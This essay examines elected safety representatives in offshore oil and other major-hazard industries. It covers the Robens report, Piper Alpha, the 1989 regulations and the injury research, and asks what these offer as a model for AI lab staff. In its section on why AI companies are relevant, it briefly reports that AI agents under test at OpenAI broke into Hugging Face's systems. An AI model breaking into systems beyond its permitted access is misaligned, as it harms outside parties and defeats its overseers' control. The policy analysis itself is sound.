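# Worker safety representatives as a model for AI lab employees

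## What worker participation in safety means, and why it is proposed for AI labs

Worker participation in safety means giving employees a formal part in controlling the dangers of their workplace. Many countries have written it into law. Employees may choose colleagues to inspect the site, sit on a committee with managers, stop work that looks dangerous, or report a hazard without losing their jobs. British coalminers have had a statutory right to appoint their own inspectors since 1872. Worker participation is especially important in industries where one accident can kill many people, and some people now propose it for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

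Laws known as major-hazard regimes govern sites such as offshore platforms, refineries and chemical plants. They make a particular company or person, the duty holder, responsible for controlling the hazard. On an oil platform, this is usually the company running it. In many of these regimes, the duty holder must write a safety case, a document showing the regulator that it has identified the major hazards and controls them. The regulator then tests that argument, so it does not have to specify every piece of equipment.

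### The reasoning of the Robens report

The modern British system goes back to a committee that the government appointed in May 1970 under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee spent two years reviewing all the law on safety at work, and the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, announced its report to the Commons on 19 July 1972, as Hansard (1972) records. Lawyers still refer to the report. For example, Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, enclosed the full text with a letter to a Queensland parliamentary committee investigating wage theft.

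When the committee sat, around 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and about half a million were injured. Its first complaint was that the country had too much safety law, with nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under them. Inspectors could never visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough to enforce it all, and enforcement would not have prevented most accidents anyway. The committee heard that perhaps one in six common accidents, such as falls and dropped loads, involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966, factory inspectors monitored 140 construction sites for six months and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches.

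Rules also went out of date. The regulations for chemical works dated from 1922, long before petrochemical plants reached their modern scale, and a set from 1921 covered a lead-making process that industry no longer used. The committee thought it was worse that having so many rules led people to see safety as the inspector's job. The Robens report called apathy the most important single cause of accidents at work and concluded that the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It proposed that the state set a framework within which firms would regulate themselves.

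A safety representative is a worker whom colleagues or their union choose to speak for them on safety. Representatives are proposed partly because they know closely how people on the shop floor really do the job. A firm that regulates itself also needs someone inside it who will check. The committee wanted representatives to inspect the workplace and have direct contact with government inspectors, and it rated them above joint committees of managers and workers. A joint committee may well need goodwill on both sides, but a representative with the power to inspect can find a fault even where management doubts the value of worker participation. The committee did not believe that a responsible employer would then ignore the fault.

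The committee's recommendation was milder than this reasoning suggests. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, wanted the law to require employers to accept union requests for representatives and committees. The Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, replied that the law cannot compel two sides to cooperate. The committee recommended a general duty to consult employees, without specifying the form. It admitted that inspectors could not strictly enforce this duty, but expected it to give workers useful leverage. It also conceded that nobody had a credible way to measure how consultation affected day-to-day safety.

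The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* traces both the Act and Britain's present safety regulator to the report, and notes that some critics have thought the report's philosophy naive. Its claim most open to that charge is that employers and workers have a "greater natural identity of interest" on safety than on most other matters. If a manager with a production target and a worker standing next to the hazard want different things, a duty to talk will not achieve much unless the worker also has some power.

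### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by the oil company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 one of its two condensate pumps, which handled the liquid that separates out of natural gas, was out of service for maintenance. A crew had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve, under a separate work permit, and almost certainly closed the opening with a metal plate. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, describe how information about the missing valve was not passed on. Suspended permits went to the safety office instead of the control room, the office filed them by trade instead of location, and the lead operators did not go through them at shift change. At about 21.45 the other pump tripped. The night shift knew that the first pump was awaiting maintenance, but not that its valve was gone, and they appear to have started that pump.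 The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, thought it most likely that some 30 kg of condensate escaped past the loose plate and ignited, causing the explosion at about 22.00.

Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent oil down the same export line as Piper Alpha. The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and the other two platforms kept producing. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed back to the burning platform and fed a fire under its gas pipes. The first of these pipes burst at about 22.20. Tartan began to shut down oil production at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the lost communications. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind accidents, treats Claymore's slowness as a decision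 that needs its own explanation. It also reports Cullen's view that a shutdown before 22.20 would probably have delayed the first rupture, though he was less sure what effect a later one would have had. Of the 226 people on board Piper Alpha, 165 died, as did two crewmen from a rescue vessel.

Worker participation would not necessarily have prevented the failure at shift change, when information was lost between one group of workers and another. The better argument for it concerns the months and years before the disaster. In September 1987 an accident on the platform killed a contract rigger and exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handover, which Occidental did not fix. Tombs's *Piper Alpha* collected other warnings. A former Occidental manager said that two men had smelled gas the day before the disaster, and that one of them, a welder, had refused to light his torch. The company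 replied that such reports had reached a foreman but never the shore. Many men kept quiet for fear of not getting work in the North Sea again. Tombs was writing before the inquiry reported and relied partly on newspapers, so the individual stories need some caution, but his conclusion that managers discounted warnings because of who gave them does not depend on any one story.

Britain's rules on safety representatives did not then extend offshore, and Tombs adds that British offshore workers, unlike Norwegian ones, had no formal right to stop a job. Piper Alpha did have a safety committee, and it was one of the few platforms where the employer recognised a union as bargaining for its staff. According to a trade union magazine that Tombs cites, the committee was so ineffective that its two union representatives resigned in 1983. Cullen's 1990 report included recommendations on the workforce,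 and in a debate the following March the government listed stronger workforce involvement among its five goals for offshore safety (Hansard, 1991).

### Five institutions

Participation takes several forms, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. The table shows the usual pattern, though details vary by country.

| Institution | Who holds the power | Against whom | What it compels |
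|---|---|---|---|
| Safety representative (in Norway, safety delegate) | A worker whom colleagues or their union choose | The employer | The employer must allow inspections, hand over safety information and consult the representative |
| Safety committee | Managers and representatives of one workplace, sitting together | The management of that workplace | Management must meet and hear what representatives raise; it normally keeps the decision |
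| Tripartite body | Government, employers and workers across an industry | No single employer | Very little directly; it gives each party a hearing on rules and risks |
| Stop-work authority | An individual worker or a representative | Whoever is directing the job | The job halts while someone checks the danger |
| Protected reporting | A worker who reports wrongdoing or danger (a protected disclosure) | The employer | The employer must not retaliate by dismissal, blacklisting or other harm; the hazard itself may stay as it is |

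Wage bargaining differs from worker participation in safety, even where the same union does both. In bargaining, each side gives something up to get something else, and a union may fairly accept longer shifts for more money. According to the Robens report, there is no legitimate scope for such bargaining on safety, where the interests of the two sides are closer than on most other matters. Safety and wage bargaining are harder to separate in practice, because staffing levels, shift lengths and the use of contractors all affect both safety and cost. On Piper Alpha, only 37 of the 223 crew whom Tombs counts worked for Occidental. The others worked for contractors, and contract workers were less likely to have union support.

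A safety representative also differs from a safety officer, a specialist whom management appoints, pays and can reassign, and who advises managers much as a personnel officer does. Britain's factories had about 1,500 full-time safety officers when Robens's committee reported. Some were senior professionals, and some did little beyond keeping records and issuing protective clothing. The committee valued the role but hesitated to make it compulsory, partly because other people may relax once safety is somebody else's job. An officer may well know more about the hazard than a representative does, but the officer answers to management and the representative to the workers, which matters when managers don't welcome the advice.

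### From being told to having a veto

Nearly every dispute about these institutions is over how strong a right they give workers. The weakest is the right to information, where the employer must tell workers what it has decided or what it knows. Consultation is stronger, because the employer must ask workers before it decides and listen to their answer, though it can then go ahead anyway. A veto is stronger still, because the decision cannot take effect unless the workers' side agrees.

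The fire pumps on Piper Alpha illustrate the difference between a right to information, a right to consultation and a veto. The pumps drew in sea water hard enough to injure a diver near the intake, so Occidental switched them from automatic to manual start whenever divers were in the water, which was most of the time. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching the controls, and the platform's own system put no water on the blaze. The system might have failed even on automatic, since the explosion may have damaged it. With a right to information, the crew would have known that the pumps were on manual. With a right to consultation, a representative could have pointed out, before the practice began, that other platforms overrode the automatic start only while a diver was working near the intake. With a veto, the representative could have blocked the arrangement until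 Occidental changed it.

A safety representative might not have refused the practice, and might even have defended it, because it protected the divers from a danger everyone could picture while leaving everybody exposed to a fire that seemed very unlikely. According to SINTEF, an audit had already recommended that Occidental change the practice. This was the right advice, but the auditors had no power to insist on it, and the practice continued. Giving workers more power helps only to the extent that they judge the risk well.

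Stop-work authority is a narrow veto. It can halt one job for a short time because of danger, but it doesn't extend to the plan behind the job. Robens's committee recommended nothing stronger than consultation, and most of the legal rights representatives have today are still rights to be informed and consulted.

### Why AI companies

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes or improves a model in a training run, a long computation on a very large number of specialised chips that adjusts the model's internal settings until it performs well. Evaluation means testing what the model can do, including unwanted abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and how it behaves when given tools and a task. The company's own staff do most of this testing, sometimes alongside a third-party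 evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or checks safety practices. Release is the decision to let customers or the public use the model. These steps overlap, because staff test models during training and often use them internally well before release. A dangerous model can therefore do harm before it is released.

The comparison with offshore work is being made in 2026 because of recent events at AI companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, AI company staff set out their own concerns in a letter. Dismissals at OpenAI have also drawn more attention to what employees risk by speaking up. The older arguments for worker participation fit AI labs well too. Robens's committee doubted that detailed rules could keep pace with industrial chemistry, and AI changes much faster. As in a refinery,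 employees are likely to be the first to see a problem. Cullen, speaking thirty years after Piper Alpha, remarked on how often signs of danger had preceded the major accidents he had read about.

AI companies already employ people to work on safety, but in Robens's terms these employees are closer to safety officers than to representatives, since management hires them, sets their tasks and can reassign them. Another difference is that a worker who spotted a gas leak on Piper Alpha was protecting his own life, whereas the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on people outside the company. It is therefore unclear whether powers designed for workers who share the danger would help if given to workers who mostly do not, and if so, which of the five are worth copying and how far up the scale from information to veto they should go.

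## Elected safety representatives: powers, protection and practice

Britain gave its offshore workers safety representatives while Lord Cullen was still inquiring into Piper Alpha. After consulting employers and unions (Hansard, 1989), the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, laid *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* before Parliament on 12 June 1989. The regulations, known in the industry as SI 971, took effect that September. They entitle the crew of an oil or gas installation to elect representatives who can inspect it, investigate accidents, see documents and write to the regulator, but management still makes the decisions.

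### Who votes

The regulations cover any installation that is at its working station and normally has people on board. Its workforce is everyone who works on or from it, whether employed or self-employed, except the installation manager, who is in charge on board. This wide definition matters because most people on a platform usually work for contractors, as they did on Piper Alpha. It gives a caterer or scaffolder the same vote as the oil company's own technicians.

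The manager must divide the workforce into at least two constituencies of three to forty people each, and may draw them by area of the platform, type of work, employer or some other objective test. The size of each constituency should reflect how hazardous the work is. The manager posts the proposed boundaries and considers any objections that arrive within a set period of up to five weeks. Once the platform has a safety committee, the manager consults the committee instead.

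Each constituency elects one representative for two years. A candidate needs a nominator and a seconder from the same constituency, and the manager must give every candidate reasonable facilities to campaign. If two or more people stand, the manager holds a secret ballot. A sole candidate takes the seat without a vote. If nobody stands, the manager must record the fact in the installation's logbook and post an updated list of the constituency's members every month until someone stands.

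The manager therefore runs nearly the whole process, even though the representatives will mostly be taking their complaints to that same manager. The way boundaries are drawn can decide who gets heard. For example, if the manager groups a contractor's twelve scaffolders with 25 of the operator's technicians, the technicians can outvote them at every election. The secret ballot and the public notices offer some protection, and a worker who thinks a ballot was unfair can complain to the government, which can annul it and order another.

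Representatives lose the post if they resign, are away from the installation for twelve weeks in a row, or stop being employed. The last condition is a serious weakness, because an employer can remove a representative by ending their job, and nothing in the 1989 text prevents this. Parliament passed a separate Act against victimisation offshore in 1992. Representatives who move between platforms can sometimes keep the post. If everyone in their constituency has the same employer, they can take it to another platform where that employer's staff have a constituency with no representative, until their two-year term ends.

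### What a representative may do

Representatives may investigate potential hazards, accidents and their constituents' complaints, and raise their findings with the manager or any employer on board. They also speak for their constituents when government inspectors visit. None of this is a legal duty, so a volunteer representative who overlooks a corroded pipe commits no offence.

A representative may inspect any part of the installation or its equipment every three months, after giving reasonable written notice, and more often if the manager and the representative's employer agree. After a notifiable accident, the representative may inspect the scene as soon as it is safe, and any other part of the installation where the cause might lie. In 2012 the government raised the threshold for reporting an injury from more than three days off work to more than seven. It amended the offshore rules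 at the same time so that representatives could still inspect after an injury that caused more than three days off work, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations* (2012).

An accident killed a rigger on Piper Alpha in September 1987. Under the later rules, safety representatives could have inspected the scene, traced the cause to the weak permit and handover systems, and raised both problems with the manager. They could also have put them on the safety committee's agenda every three months, but they could not have made Occidental fix them.

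Representatives have a right to copies of any document on occupational health and safety that the law requires the installation to keep, apart from an identifiable person's health record. The duty holder, the manager and every employer on board must also give them whatever safety information they need for the role. One exception is information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the undertaking" for reasons other than its effect on health and safety. A company can use this exception to protect a trade secret, but not to hide a hazard merely because it is embarrassing. The regulations don't settle what happens when a trade secret is also important to safety.

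The representatives' strongest power applies when two or more of them think that an activity carries an imminent risk of serious injury. The manager must then send an inspector a written report as soon as reasonably practicable, even if the manager disagrees with them. A representative may also write to the inspector directly. Since 1991 these inspectors have worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main safety regulator, which took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy on Cullen's recommendation, according to Hansard (1999). The job does not have to stop while the report is on its way, and stopping it is a separate power. Because the provision needs two representatives on board at the same time, HSE asked companies in *Application of SI971 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) to try to keep at least two on each rotation.

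Employers must give representatives the time off they need, on normal pay, to do the work and train for it. The 1989 text made each representative's own employer responsible for training. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, a circular for inspectors, makes the duty holder responsible instead. This is sensible, since a small contractor has little reason to train someone for the benefit of the whole platform. Most training still takes place during representatives' leave, under an arrangement for payment, although representatives can insist on doing it in working time. A company that breaches any of these obligations commits a criminal offence unless it can show that it took all due care.

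### The committee and the safety case

If an installation has even one safety representative, the duty holder must set up a safety committee. The manager chairs it, and management may appoint one other member. All the representatives sit on it, and the committee can add anyone else only by a unanimous vote. Representatives will therefore usually outnumber managers, but their power is limited because the committee can only review matters and make recommendations to the manager who chairs it. The committee must meet within six weeks and then at least every three months. The company must keep the minutes ashore for at least six years, which leaves a dated record of what the workforce raised.

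Representatives gained a say in the safety case in 1992, when new regulations introduced safety cases offshore. They became entitled to a written summary, to see the whole document, and to copies of any parts they needed. The duty holder also had to consult them while preparing it. HSE's *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases* describes how the government extended this duty in 2005 to reviews and revisions. This mattered because a platform may operate for decades on a case that the company has revised many times.

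The 2005 rules also required the safety case to include a summary of how the company had consulted the representatives. Companies had until April 2009 to add one to existing cases. The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, keep the requirement in a schedule, *Particulars to be included in a safety case*, which covers any worker involvement in preparing the document. They also describe working effectively with elected representatives and protecting whistleblowers as parts of a strong safety culture.

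Consultation on the safety case lets representatives question the plan behind a job as well as the job itself. A safety case would now have to justify a practice like Occidental's, which left the fire pumps on manual, and a representative could object to it at that stage. The regulator can check the company's summary of the consultation, but the summary has to cover only how the company consulted, not what the representatives advised. A company could therefore list its meetings and leave out any objections.

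### How other regimes differ

Other major-hazard regimes and general safety laws give workers a say in different ways. On land in Britain, the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 apply where an employer recognises a union. Norway's rules are in its Working Environment Act, which applies both offshore and on land. The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 covers plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and Britain implemented it through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. In the United States, refineries and many chemical plants come under the federal process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, whose paragraph (c) covers employee participation.

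| Law | Who speaks for the workers | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore regulations, 1989 | A representative whom each constituency elects, contractors included | Allow inspections, supply documents, give paid time and training, run a committee, consult on the safety case |
| British onshore regulations, 1977 | Representatives whom a recognised union appoints | Allow inspections, supply documents, give paid time, consult on changes that affect safety, set up a committee if two representatives ask for one |
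| Norway's Working Environment Act | Safety delegates whom the workers elect | Consult delegates when planning changes, train them, respond to their warnings, share a committee with workers in all but small workplaces |
| Seveso III and its British version | Nobody in particular | Consult the people who work on site about the internal emergency plan, and involve them in safety management |
| US process safety rule, paragraph (c) | Employees and any representatives they have | Write a participation plan, consult on hazard analyses and the rest of the safety programme, give access to the results |

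The two British schemes give representatives similar powers but cover different workers. On land, later rules, from 1996, let an employer who recognises no union consult staff either directly or through representatives elected by the staff. Those elected representatives have no right to inspect the workplace. An offshore worker with no union can therefore elect someone with powers that only a union's appointee would have on land.

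Norway gives safety delegates the strongest duties and powers. A British representative may ignore a hazard without breaking the law, but a Norwegian delegate who learns of a danger must warn the employer. If the employer does not act within a reasonable time, the delegate must take the matter to the working environment committee or the regulator. Delegates can also halt dangerous work. Workers and the employer have equal numbers on the committee and take turns choosing the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie. Unlike its British offshore counterpart, the committee can order the employer to carry out specific measures if it thinks this necessary to protect life or health. An employer who cannot do so must refer the matter to the regulator.

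The chemical rules are narrower, and they involve workers at different stages. Seveso III requires operators to consult workers on the internal emergency plan, but not on the safety report, the equivalent of an offshore safety case, in which the operator argues that the plant is safe. The American rule involves workers earlier, in the hazard analysis, where engineers work out how a process could fail and how to prevent it. It also gives employees and their representatives firmer access to trade secrets than the British rules do. They can see secret information in the hazard analysis, though the employer may first require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. But the American rule doesn't provide for elections or paid time for the work, so in a plant without a union there may be no one whose job it is to use these rights.

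### Elected by the crew or appointed by a union

The unions wanted the government to extend the 1977 rules offshore so that they could appoint the representatives themselves. In the Commons debate on the Cullen report in March 1991, the Labour MP Gavin Strang argued that a representative with union backing was, on average, more likely to be effective. The argument rested largely on workers' fear of reprisals. Another Labour MP, Chris Mullin, said contract workers knew that asking questions, even about safety, could get "not required back" put on their files. According to Hansard, John Wakeham, by then the energy secretary, replied that every worker had a right to representation, whether or not they were in a union, and that anyone with evidence of victimisation should send it to him. In a later exchange in Hansard, another MP, Robert Hughes, reminded a minister that MPs had heard during the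 debate of people who suddenly lost their jobs after joining safety committees.

Wakeham's request for evidence was reasonable, but workers who fear blacklisting are unlikely to put their names to a complaint. The shortage of proven cases is therefore a poor measure of how common the practice was.

Both sides claimed Cullen's support. He had pointed out that industrial relations were outside his remit and took no view on whether companies should recognise unions. He thought that having unions appoint representatives "could be of some benefit". Lord Cavendish, the government's spokesman in the Lords, explained in Hansard that Cullen mainly had in mind the help a union can give in resisting pressure. But Cullen did not want the 1977 rules to replace the 1989 ones. Few offshore workers belonged to unions, few employers recognised one, and a platform's crew might work for many companies. Since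 the 1977 rules apply only where an employer recognises a union, switching to them would have left much of the workforce with no representatives. He supported the government's plan to review the 1989 rules after two years.

Cullen also recommended that the regulator, operators and contractors encourage the workforce to take part in safety, and that first-line supervisors in particular involve their teams day to day. HSE's *Play your part!*, a booklet for offshore workers, grew out of this recommendation. A crew that talks to its supervisor every morning may well catch more hazards than a committee that meets every three months. But this involvement depends on the supervisor, who is also under pressure to finish the job.

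Cullen objected to the 1977 rules mostly because of their coverage, while the unions were mostly concerned with independence. These concerns are compatible, since Parliament could have let unions appoint representatives wherever employers recognised them and let everyone else elect their own with the same powers. The rules on land since 1996 come close to this, but elected representatives have weaker powers. Offshore, the choice in 1991 was between representatives for everybody and better-protected representatives for a minority. I think Cullen was right to prefer the first, provided that the protection followed.

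Gourlay (1998), in *Industrial relations in the North Sea oil and gas industry 1965-1995*, found that unions had also demanded seats on safety committees as a way to win recognition from employers, without success. Gourlay also found no basis for the claim that the industry was putting profit ahead of preventing accidents. If employers saw the demand for seats as a step towards wage bargaining, that would help to explain why they resisted it, but it does not weaken the argument about fear.

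Critics of the regime think its problems go beyond how representatives are chosen. For his doctoral thesis, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, which Tombs supervised, Whyte (1999) interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and government inspectors. He concluded that the system set up after Piper Alpha had failed to protect crews and that the HSE had let it deteriorate, which he attributed to labour's weakness against the oil companies. He draws on a 1973 study by Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong, who tested the Robens committee's belief that employers and workers want much the same thing on safety. They examined five accidents at a factory where they expected a good record, with a progressive management whose motto put safety before production. All five had happened while workers were trying to keep production going or restart it. Foremen were pressing them to do so, and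 the workers' bonuses depended on output.

Five accidents in one factory cannot show how common this is. Whyte also writes from an openly Marxist position and argues that research should take sides, so his interviews are better evidence of how workers saw the system than of how safe it was. Still, the factory study describes a believable way for representation to fail, in which representatives rely on management's goodwill and have the least of it when a stoppage would cost the most. Woolfson, Beck and Foster reach a similar judgement on the North Sea. They describe an industry that quietly resisted the Cullen reforms and kept worrying about costs, and they doubt its claims of radical improvement in safety.

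Union appointment has its own weakness. The Employment Relations Act 1999 raised the prospect of compulsory union recognition. Woolfson and Beck (2004) argue in *Union recognition in Britain's offshore oil and gas industry* that offshore employers responded by making partnership-style deals with unions affiliated to the Trades Union Congress to keep out a rival, the OILC. If Woolfson and Beck are right, an employer can influence which union represents its staff, and a union that owes its position partly to the employer may not be the independent check that Strang had in mind.

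### What inspectors found

In 2010 the HSE carried out the fullest published check of whether companies were following the 1989 rules. Over six months it made 41 inspections covering 25 duty holders. SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011), a report in a trade magazine for safety professionals, gives the results. After 18 inspections, inspectors sent formal letters because the company was only partly complying. They were satisfied with the other 23 installations but gave verbal advice at 16 of them, so seven of the 41 inspections led to neither a letter nor advice.

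Companies did best on safety committees, with general compliance at 35 of the 41 installations, and worst on consultation. In 13 cases representatives felt management had informed rather than consulted them, and in another 10 they said consultation took place but could be better. If each case was at a different installation, representatives were dissatisfied with consultation at more than half of the installations. Some representatives had not had even basic training. TUC (2011) reports that the HSE also identified "limited use of powers" by representatives.

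The head of the HSE's offshore division called the results encouraging. Jake Molloy, an organiser for the RMT union, which the OILC had by then joined, said that the most basic part of involving workers was missing after 22 years. Both views fit the figures, because companies mostly did what an inspector can easily check, such as holding committee meetings, but often fell short on consulting representatives before making decisions. The figures do not show why representatives left powers unused. They might be afraid, lack training or time, or see no need to use them. An expert panel under Geoffrey Maitland of Imperial College London, which reviewed British offshore safety after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, concluded, as SHP reported, that the industry would get more from its representatives if they received more training than the legal minimum.

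In May 2018 a minister told Parliament that 26 inspections devoted to workforce engagement had led the HSE to raise, in writing, more than 50 failures to comply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2018). The 2010 figures count installations and the 2018 figures count failures, so we can't tell from them whether compliance had improved or worsened.

Complaints that year came from inside the companies as well as from the unions. Energy Voice reported a talk by Allan Smillie, a safety adviser at the oil company Taqa, at a conference marking 30 years since Piper Alpha. Smillie said that operators treated the regulations as a guide rather than as law, and he described box-ticking, time pressure and too little support for representatives. He also said that committees struggled to meet regularly and that some representatives still feared the words "not required back". Smillie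 had helped set up a scheme at Taqa that gave representatives points for what they did. The points became charity donations, and the best platforms got extra money for their welfare funds. Representatives recorded thousands of actions. This shows that they will do more when a company backs them, although the count doesn't measure how many actions removed a serious hazard.

The industry's own safety body, Step Change in Safety, responded in 2019 with three guides, one each for representatives, installation managers and onshore departments. Its director, Steve Rae, who survived Piper Alpha, acknowledged that many people saw the regulations as ineffective. At the launch, which Energy Voice covered, the HSE's head of workforce engagement said he had received four complaints that year from representatives who felt they had suffered discrimination. He wanted employers to leave safety work out of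 representatives' annual appraisals. One representative at the event described big improvements in how managers involved representatives, while another said there were still plenty of "backward" employers.

The HSE circular for inspectors, last updated in July 2024, lists several of the same problems. Companies have not always consulted effectively on changes to safety cases, and inspectors should check that representatives get the time they are due. Crews are smaller than when the government wrote the rules, and more of their members work for contractors, so some companies may find parts of the regulations hard to apply. Inspectors are to allow for a company's efforts to follow the spirit of the rules. The circular singles out contractors because they often have nobody to cover for a representative. If a contractor has three scaffolders on board and one is a representative, the other two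 have to cover that person's work during inspections.

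## Whether safety representatives reduce accidents

British regulators and unions have often defended safety representatives by citing a finding that factories with union safety committees have about half as many injuries as factories where managers handle safety alone. The TUC's *The Union Effect* repeats the figure, and the government used it in its 2000 safety strategy. It comes from a single study, and researchers who tried to reproduce the result failed. Better evidence that representatives prevent injuries comes from American coal mines, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they prevent disasters.

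### The British factory surveys

In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) studied 432 private factories in a 1990 national survey, the first in Britain to record both a workplace's injuries and its safety arrangements. They sorted the factories into eight groups. In one group, managers handled safety without consulting anyone. The other factories had a workers' representative or a joint committee, and the groups differed in whether the committee dealt only with safety and in how many of its employee members the unions chose. They then estimated each group's injury rate, controlling for the factories' size, industry, region and workforce make-up.

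In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey. The table compares the two sets of estimates for the main groups, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

| How the factory managed safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
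| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The claim about half the injuries is based on the difference between 10.6 and 4.9. When the study was repeated, the difference was 0.6, too small to distinguish from chance. Even in the original results, little of the difference could be credited to unions, because committees with no union-chosen members did nearly as well as those with only union-chosen ones.

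Nichols and colleagues blamed the statistical model, which had 42 variables for 432 factories. Some of its categories contained only a handful of factories, so a small difference in how researchers sorted them could change the result a lot. When they merged all the forms of consultation into one group, they estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees in that group, compared with 3.4 where managers handled safety alone. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that firms should not leave safety to managers alone, but that the survey could not show which kind of committee works best.

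Using a later survey, from 1998, Fenn and Ashby (2004) found in *Workplace Risk, Establishment Size and Union Density* that workplaces with safety committees or a larger share of union members reported more injuries and illnesses. Nichols and colleagues describe another analysis of this survey, by Robinson and Smallman, in which workplaces had fewer injuries if they had general committees with union appointees, but more if they had specialist safety committees with union appointees. There is no obvious reason why a committee that dealt only with safety would endanger workers while one that also discussed other business protected them, so these results probably reflect something other than the committees' work.

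### Which workplaces have representatives

One likely explanation is that dangerous workplaces are more likely to have representatives in the first place. Workers who fear injury have more reason to join a union, and in 1990 only unionised workplaces in Britain had a legal right to demand a safety committee. A survey that covers each workplace only once would then show more injuries where there are committees, even if the committees were preventing some injuries.

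According to Hazards, a magazine sympathetic to unions, Litwin's *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (2000) concluded that unions "gravitate towards accident prone workplaces" and then reduce injuries there. The magazine also reports Litwin's estimate that the injury rate was 24% lower where a union was present. Nichols and colleagues were unconvinced because Litwin had used an unconventional method on only a fraction of the available workplaces.

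Nichols and colleagues tested for the problem in the 1998 survey and found that they could not treat the presence of a committee as independent of the injury rate. After correcting for this, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 36 without. The estimates favour consultation, but the size of the gap is doubtful because both figures are well above the 16 per 1,000 recorded for manufacturing as a whole in that survey. The same three researchers reanalysed the 1990 survey with better statistical techniques in Tasiran, Nichols and Walters (2007), *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*. This time they concluded that workplaces do better with representatives, and with union input into their committees, than without. A result that depends this much on the technique is a weak basis for policy, although the later work supports representatives.

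### Coal mines and unreported injuries

Representatives can also raise the number of recorded injuries even when no more people are getting hurt. A worker who fears dismissal may keep quiet about a bad back, and a union makes it safer to report one. A workplace with a good representative may therefore look more dangerous than one where people hide their injuries.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tested for this using data from 2,645 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. She separated injuries by how easily a mine could conceal them. Deaths are very hard to hide, as are what she called traumatic injuries, such as amputations, fractures and burns. Strains and injuries that build up over time are much easier to leave out of the records, and doctors may disagree about whether work caused them. If union miners report more freely, union mines should look worst relative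 to non-union mines on the injuries that are easiest to hide.

Her results followed this pattern. After allowing for differences such as size, age, location and past safety record, union mines reported about 35% more non-traumatic injuries than other mines and 15% more injuries overall, but they had about 23% fewer traumatic injuries and 65% fewer deaths. A researcher who had only the total would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous. Most earlier studies of American coal had found either more injuries at union mines or no difference, and the higher numbers that Fenn and Ashby found in Britain may partly reflect better reporting too.

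The estimate for traumatic injuries is fairly precise, with a likely range of 14% to 32% fewer. The range for deaths is wider, at 29% to 83% fewer, because only 353 miners died in the whole period, 75 of them at union mines. From 2005 to 2010, when few union mines remained, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

Morantz could not rule out other explanations. She had no figures for the age or pay of the miners at each mine, and national surveys suggest that union miners were older. She also could not learn much from mines that gained or lost a union, because only about 6% did, and more than half of those had a major disruption around the same time, such as a change of owner or a collapse in output. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers think, her figures understate the benefit of unions. She also mentions the opposite possibility, that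 the companies spending the least on safety try hardest to keep unions out, though she knew of no research confirming it.

The United Mine Workers, the union at most of these mines, gave its safety representatives much more power and support than British law gives offshore ones. Committees at the mines carried out their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors. Under an agreement with the employers' association, they could shut a dangerous section in extreme cases. Regional and national union staff supported them. Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had 30% fewer traumatic injuries, but among the smaller half there was no clear reduction. Morantz suggests that a union may struggle to keep an active committee going at a small mine. Her study is therefore good evidence that well-supported representatives with real power reduce injuries, but much weaker evidence that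 one elected worker with little time and no organisation supporting them would do so.

### Close union elections

Because dangerous workplaces attract unions, economists have compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. The two groups are probably much alike, including in how dangerous they are, so if their safety records then diverge, the union is the most likely cause.

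Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, found that unions had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. Rates did shift downwards among workplaces with fewer than two cases a year per 100 full-time workers, most clearly in manufacturing and in larger groups of workers. Sojourner (2014), in *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, studied deaths and could not tell whether unions had little effect or the data were too noisy to show one.

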